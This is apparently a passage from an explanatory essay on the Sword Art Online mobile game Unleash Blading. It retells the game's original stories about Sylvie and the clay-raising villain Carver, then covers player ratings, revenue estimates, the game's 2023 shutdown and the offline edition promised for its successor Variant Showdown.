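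An army might prefer a soldier who can do this to one who rebels or one who freezes as Raios did. But it would have to trust her judgement, because it couldn't know in advance which orders she would set aside, and it would have to accept the risk she took. Her last recorded loss of control left Bercouli fighting for his life, and he was a far stronger fighter than a child. The writers let her off lightly. After losing the eye, she can see clearly through her own fog for the first time, and it doesn't harm Shirley. The event would have been a harder test if the danger that justified the order had still been there.

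### Sylvie's clay parents

Sylvie, another exchange student, comes to the Human Empire for revenge. She is a young Dark Knight who saw Bercouli kill her parents during the war, when they were guarding ropes that the Dark Territory's army had stretched across a gorge. Scheta recommends her for the exchange without knowing this. Sylvie is outraged, then realises that she could study her enemies and perhaps find Bercouli.

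Sylvie gets on with Shirley at first, since both find the Empire bewildering. When Shirley says she wants to avenge Lipia, Sylvie takes this to mean killing Eydis and talks about restarting the war. But Shirley only wants to win a duel. She has friends in the Empire now, and orphans at home who would suffer in a war. Sylvie decides somebody must have brainwashed Shirley.

Then the knight Renly tells Sylvie that Bercouli is already dead. She also learns that Vector, whom she had revered, was Gabriel, a man from the real world, and that he had sent her parents' forces across the ropes as bait. According to TV Tropes, Asuna had made the gorge. Two visitors from outside Underworld had thus created the situation in which her parents died. Asuna was defending the Human Empire, while Gabriel was sacrificing soldiers he didn't value. Fanatio, a knight with a small child, offers to duel Sylvie in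 Bercouli's place. Sylvie can't accept, because if she won, she would do to Fanatio's child what Bercouli had done to her.

She seems ready to give up her revenge when Tolgash, the dead emperor of the south, starts a civil war in the Dark Territory. A man who calls himself Carver has brought him back. Carver makes clay creatures called minions and can give them the form of any dead person he has seen. He also seems able to control how much will they have. Tolgash and the other emperors return as arrogant as before, while the dead giant chief Sigurosig comes back as a mindless puppet. Carver appears to act out of scientific ambition and resentment that the Human Empire's council rejected his research.

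Sylvie sees her parents among the enemy's clay soldiers. She slips away at night to find them, and Carver tells her that he will turn them back into clay unless she joins Tolgash. She gives in, and Carver teaches her the words that unlock the full power of her sword. The sword comes from the bones of a beast that spent her life defending her cubs, and it responds to Sylvie's wish to protect her parents.

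All three fight Kirito, who holds back. Sylvie's father notices and scolds him for "shameful behaviour for a warrior". This reminds Sylvie of her father's advice before the war, never to shame herself as a warrior or a person. She disobeys Tolgash's order to kill Kirito, tells her parents the truth, and turns on the men who revived them, though she may lose this second chance with her family. She stabs Carver in the back, and she and Kirito kill Tolgash again.

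The two figures talk and fight like Sylvie's parents, and they recover memories of their old lives when they meet her, but whether they are really her parents is unclear. The memories surprise and delight even Carver, who could hardly have put them there if he had only sculpted what he had seen. Something of the original souls may have survived and woken when their daughter appeared. The memories may instead have come from Sylvie, since a strong will can change Underworld and her longing may have filled two clay figures with what she knew of her mother and father. The father's rebuke fits both explanations, because he repeats a principle she had already heard from him. If one of the parents knew something that Sylvie didn't, that would favor the first explanation, but TV Tropes records no such moment.

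The wiki lists the two under "Back from the Dead", and Sylvie treats them as her parents throughout, but it doesn't report any character settling whether they are the same people who died. Carver wrongs them in either case. If they are the same people, he has restored their lives to threaten them with a second death. If they are new people with old memories, he has created two minds to use as hostages, which is close to what Rath did when it raised children for a war. Tolgash's side needs fighters with some will of their own, but that will also lets the father say something that ruins the plan.

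### The Black Emperor

During the game's second-anniversary livestream on 20 November 2021, Bandai Namco announced a storyline called "The Black Emperor". The official Japanese post, which GamerBraves reproduced, called it an original sequel to *Moon Cradle* and said details would follow. Morrissy reported that it was still in development.

Carver probably belongs to "The Black Emperor". His plot revives emperors who fell in the rebellion before *Moon Cradle*, and Sword Art Online Wiki lists three of the four, Aldares, Cruiga and Hozaika, among that story's characters. Tolgash, the fourth, would fit the title. But TV Tropes doesn't mention "The Black Emperor", and no source explicitly places Carver in it.

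No source says that Bandai Namco finished the sequel, either. In November 2022 GamerBraves reported that the game had added nothing new for a month and that its last event had been a rerun. It also said that Kirito and Asuna's story was "just heating up" with the arrival of one of the Human Empire's lords. If that lord was Tolgash, players saw his defeat and Carver's death. TV Tropes' entry on Carver still says that his real attitude to the other revived emperors is "yet to be revealed".

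## Reception, closure and what survived, 2019 to 2026

Most people who rated the game liked it. In early 2020, MMOByte reported a Google Play average of about 4.4 stars out of five, from more than 53,000 ratings. AppFollow's copy of the listing, last updated on 1 July 2021, gives 4.3 from 112,061. If both are simple averages, the roughly 59,000 ratings added in between averaged about 4.2. Rounding may account for most of this small drop.

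These scores come from the global version and leave out the separate Japanese app, even though Japan brought in more money than any other country. People who gave up after an hour may not have rated the game, and a star rating doesn't separate the story from the artwork or from a lucky draw. The scores also didn't reflect the trouble the game was in, since QooApp's store still showed a rating of 4.4 when Bandai Namco announced the closure.

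Revenue had collapsed by then. GamerBraves cited AppMagic, a firm that tracks app sales, which estimated the game's total revenue at more than $59 million. Revenue peaked at over $6 million around launch, presumably in a single month, and fell steadily to $73,000 in October 2022, a little over 1 per cent of the peak. It isn't clear from the estimates whether most paying players had left or had stopped paying.

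### Few reviews, and little about AI

MMOByte's review is the fullest and is based on a few hours of play. The reviewer tried the game partly because of its Google Play score, reasoning that so many people couldn't be wrong, which means the review isn't quite independent of the ratings.

The reviewer liked the game more than expected, but didn't think it came close to the best mobile role-playing games. The characters looked very much as they do in the anime, and the reviewer thought this was probably the best-looking *Sword Art Online* game they had played on a phone. The reviewer found movement "a little jarring and disjointed at times", and bosses seemed to be bigger, stronger versions of earlier enemies. The reviewer disagreed with the store listing's claim that battles were as flashy as the anime's, and skipped most of the effects.

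The reviewer reserved judgement on the original stories, which was sensible after a few hours of play. Some of those stories, such as Sylvie's search for her dead parents, did not appear until well over a year later.

Professional critics paid the game little attention. Pocket Gamer ran two interviews with Kawai, notices about registration and release, and an item about giveaways. The most detailed judgements came from guide sites such as GamePress and Level Winner. Their writers knew the game well but were advising players on which characters to draw, and said little about the quality of its storytelling.

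MMOByte's reviewer never mentions AI, although Kawai raised the subject in his interview. The omission isn't very surprising, since the store text left out Rath's project, and a few hours of running through caves and fighting goblins would feel much like any other fantasy game.

Critics of the novels and anime do discuss artificial souls. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry on *Sword Art Online* connects Alicization with the genre's long debates about the Turing test (whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation) and the moral standing of simulated people. According to the entry, reviewers praised the later arcs for their growing ambition in treating artificial consciousness. The Goodreads reviewer who found volume 10 shallow was less favorable, though a shallow story can still be ambitious.

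The encyclopedia also describes a mixed reception for the series as a whole. Critics complained of uneven pacing, convenient rescues and a hero who was too powerful. It describes Alicization as a considerable recovery, but criticizes the series for habitually using women's suffering, often under threat of sexual violence, to motivate Kirito.

That objection is about the series, but it probably applies to much of what the game retold. It fits the game's added stories less well, because Eydis, Shirley and Sylvie suffer a great deal but mostly decide for themselves what to do about it. Kirito is present for some of this but isn't the reason for it.

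### What players asked for

Bandai Namco heard far more from players than from critics. In the 2020 interview with Pocket Gamer, Kawai said the team read comments and tweets and used them when updating the game. His examples included the skip tickets, automatic replays and guilds, groups of players who cooperate. The company planned to add guilds at the end of July 2020 and hold events for them afterwards. It also planned a major update for the first anniversary that November.

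Kawai's claim that there was demand to skip the game's battles is believable, because a publisher has little to gain from inventing it, even in a promotional interview.

The three features save time or give players company, and none of them changes the story. Players may still have cared about the story, because people tend to complain about whatever annoys them every day, such as repeating a battle they have already won many times.

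### Eydis in other games

Eydis became one of the game's most popular characters. According to TV Tropes, the developers gave her a special scout with both of her units at the time, and soon afterwards an event about what she did during the war. She was one of three winners in a contest that also included characters from Bandai Namco's other *Sword Art Online* games. In a later costume design contest, she appeared beside Kirito, Eugeo and Alice.

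She then became playable in *Memory Defrag*, another mobile game. TV Tropes calls her the first character from a *Sword Art Online* mobile game to cross over into others. The wiki dates her popularity from the release of *Unleash Blading*, but it must mean the game under its earlier name. According to Pineda's *Sword Art Online Unleash Blading Smartphone Game Ends Service in January*, *Memory Defrag* closed in August 2021, two months before Bandai Namco adopted the new name.

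Eydis also joined *Alicization Lycoris*, a larger role-playing game for consoles and PCs, as a downloadable character with her own moves. TV Tropes also reports that Bandai Namco later announced her for the sequel, *Last Recollection*. GamerBraves confirms her appearance in *Lycoris*, where it says her legacy "still lives on".

That is true of Eydis as a fighter, but a player can enjoy her moves without learning that the Church erased her sister from her memory. A joint event with *Memory Defrag* was a comedy in which she and Alice try to disrupt Kirito and Asuna's wedding. At the climax, Eydis declares that all the cute girls in the world belong to her. The event implies that she and Kirito are sharing a dream.

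Sylvie had no such later role, and when the closure was announced, GamerBraves knew of no plans to use her again. Eydis still has a following. According to TV Tropes, the series' creators have continued to release official art for her birthday, 4 September, since the game closed.

### The closure

Bandai Namco announced the closure in mid-November 2022, just before the game's third anniversary, and stopped selling diamond cubes at the same time. Final Weapon's *Sword Art Online: Unleash Blading ends service on January 16, 2023* dates the announcement to 14 November. Pineda says it came on a Tuesday, which would be the 15th. The time difference between America and Japan probably explains the discrepancy. The servers were due to close at 06:00 UTC on 16 January 2023 (15:00 in Tokyo), just under three years and two months after the game's launch.

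The notice that GamerBraves reproduced thanked players and told them to use their cubes and items before the last day. It gave no reason for the closure and didn't mention an offline version or an archive of the stories. QooApp reported that Bandai Namco hadn't said whether players of the global version would get refunds for unused cubes.

Bandai Namco had announced a newer mobile game, *Sword Art Online Variant Showdown*, in March 2022. According to QooApp, some players had speculated since then that *Unleash Blading* would close. They pointed to its slower updates and supposed that the company was moving resources to the new game. The timing fits their explanation, because *Variant Showdown* came out on 22 November, about a week after the closure notice.

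But revenue had been falling since 2019, long before *Variant Showdown* was announced. A game that earns $73,000 a month may struggle to pay for its servers, let alone new artwork and stories. The new game may have affected the timing of *Unleash Blading*'s closure more than the decision to close it.

Closures like this were common. Haffen's *Sword Art Online Unleash Blading Will Shut Down in January 2023* counted nine *Sword Art Online* mobile games since 2013 and said *Unleash Blading* would be the fifth to close. Final Weapon noted that Bandai Namco had shut down many of its mobile games in 2022. *Sword Art Online: Integral Factor*, which had been running since December 2017, survived.

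### An offline edition for the next game

*Variant Showdown* earned much less than *Unleash Blading*. PocketGamer.biz's *Sword Art Online Variant Showdown will end service on October 30th* cites an AppMagic estimate of $6.3 million over almost three years, little more than a tenth of the older game's total. More than half of the $6.3 million came in the first six weeks. Bandai Namco took the game down in September 2023 because of serious bugs and didn't bring it back until December 2024. In August 2025 it earned an estimated $45,000, and Bandai Namco announced that the game would close on 30 October.

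This time Bandai Namco gave a reason, though a vague one. Gematsu's *Sword Art Online Variant Showdown to end service on October 30* quotes the company as saying it would be difficult "to continue providing a satisfying player experience." Money was probably also a factor, since both games were earning less than $100,000 a month when the company decided to close them.

Players who cared about the story were due a much better ending in *Variant Showdown* than in *Unleash Blading*, whose story was apparently unfinished when the game ended. According to Lada's *Sword Art Online Variant Showdown Shutting Down*, new story episodes, including a final one, were scheduled through September and into October.

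Bandai Namco also promised an Offline Edition. According to Tai, in *Sword Art Online Variant Showdown Smartphone Game Ends Service, Announces Offline Edition*, it would keep the main story, side stories, main quests and several kinds of battle. Its credits would name every player who had reached level 2 and logged in before 29 August. Players had until 29 January 2026 to transfer their data.

Bandai Namco planned for the edition to keep the stories but drop the shop, daily quests, multiplayer quests and any way of strengthening characters. It would still have scouts, but Lada reports that players could only look at the characters in them and not obtain any. *Unleash Blading* would have benefited from a similar edition.

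It is unclear whether the Offline Edition came out. Tai and Lada gave its release date as 30 October, while Gematsu said November. AppGoblin's *ソードアート・オンライン ヴァリアント・ショウダウン*, a copy of the store page saved on 1 November 2025, still describes a "Memorial Edition" as planned. But it also describes the closure as still to come, so Bandai Namco may not have updated the page.

*Unleash Blading* had earned over nine times as much as the later game, yet only the later game was promised an offline edition. Revenue doesn't explain this, but timing may. The Nerd Stash's *Can You Really Preserve Server-based Online Games?* observes that more Japanese and Korean studios have begun to release versions of their games that work after the service ends, and calls this surprising because gacha games are notoriously stingy. Its examples include Nintendo's *Animal Crossing: Pocket Camp*, which became a paid offline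 game in 2024, the year after *Unleash Blading* closed.

Because *Unleash Blading* has no offline edition, its original stories survive largely through fans' notes. TV Tropes records many of the plots in detail, but it sorts them under headings such as "Cool Big Sis" and "Badass Adorable", so readers have to piece the events together. Much of the dialogue is missing.
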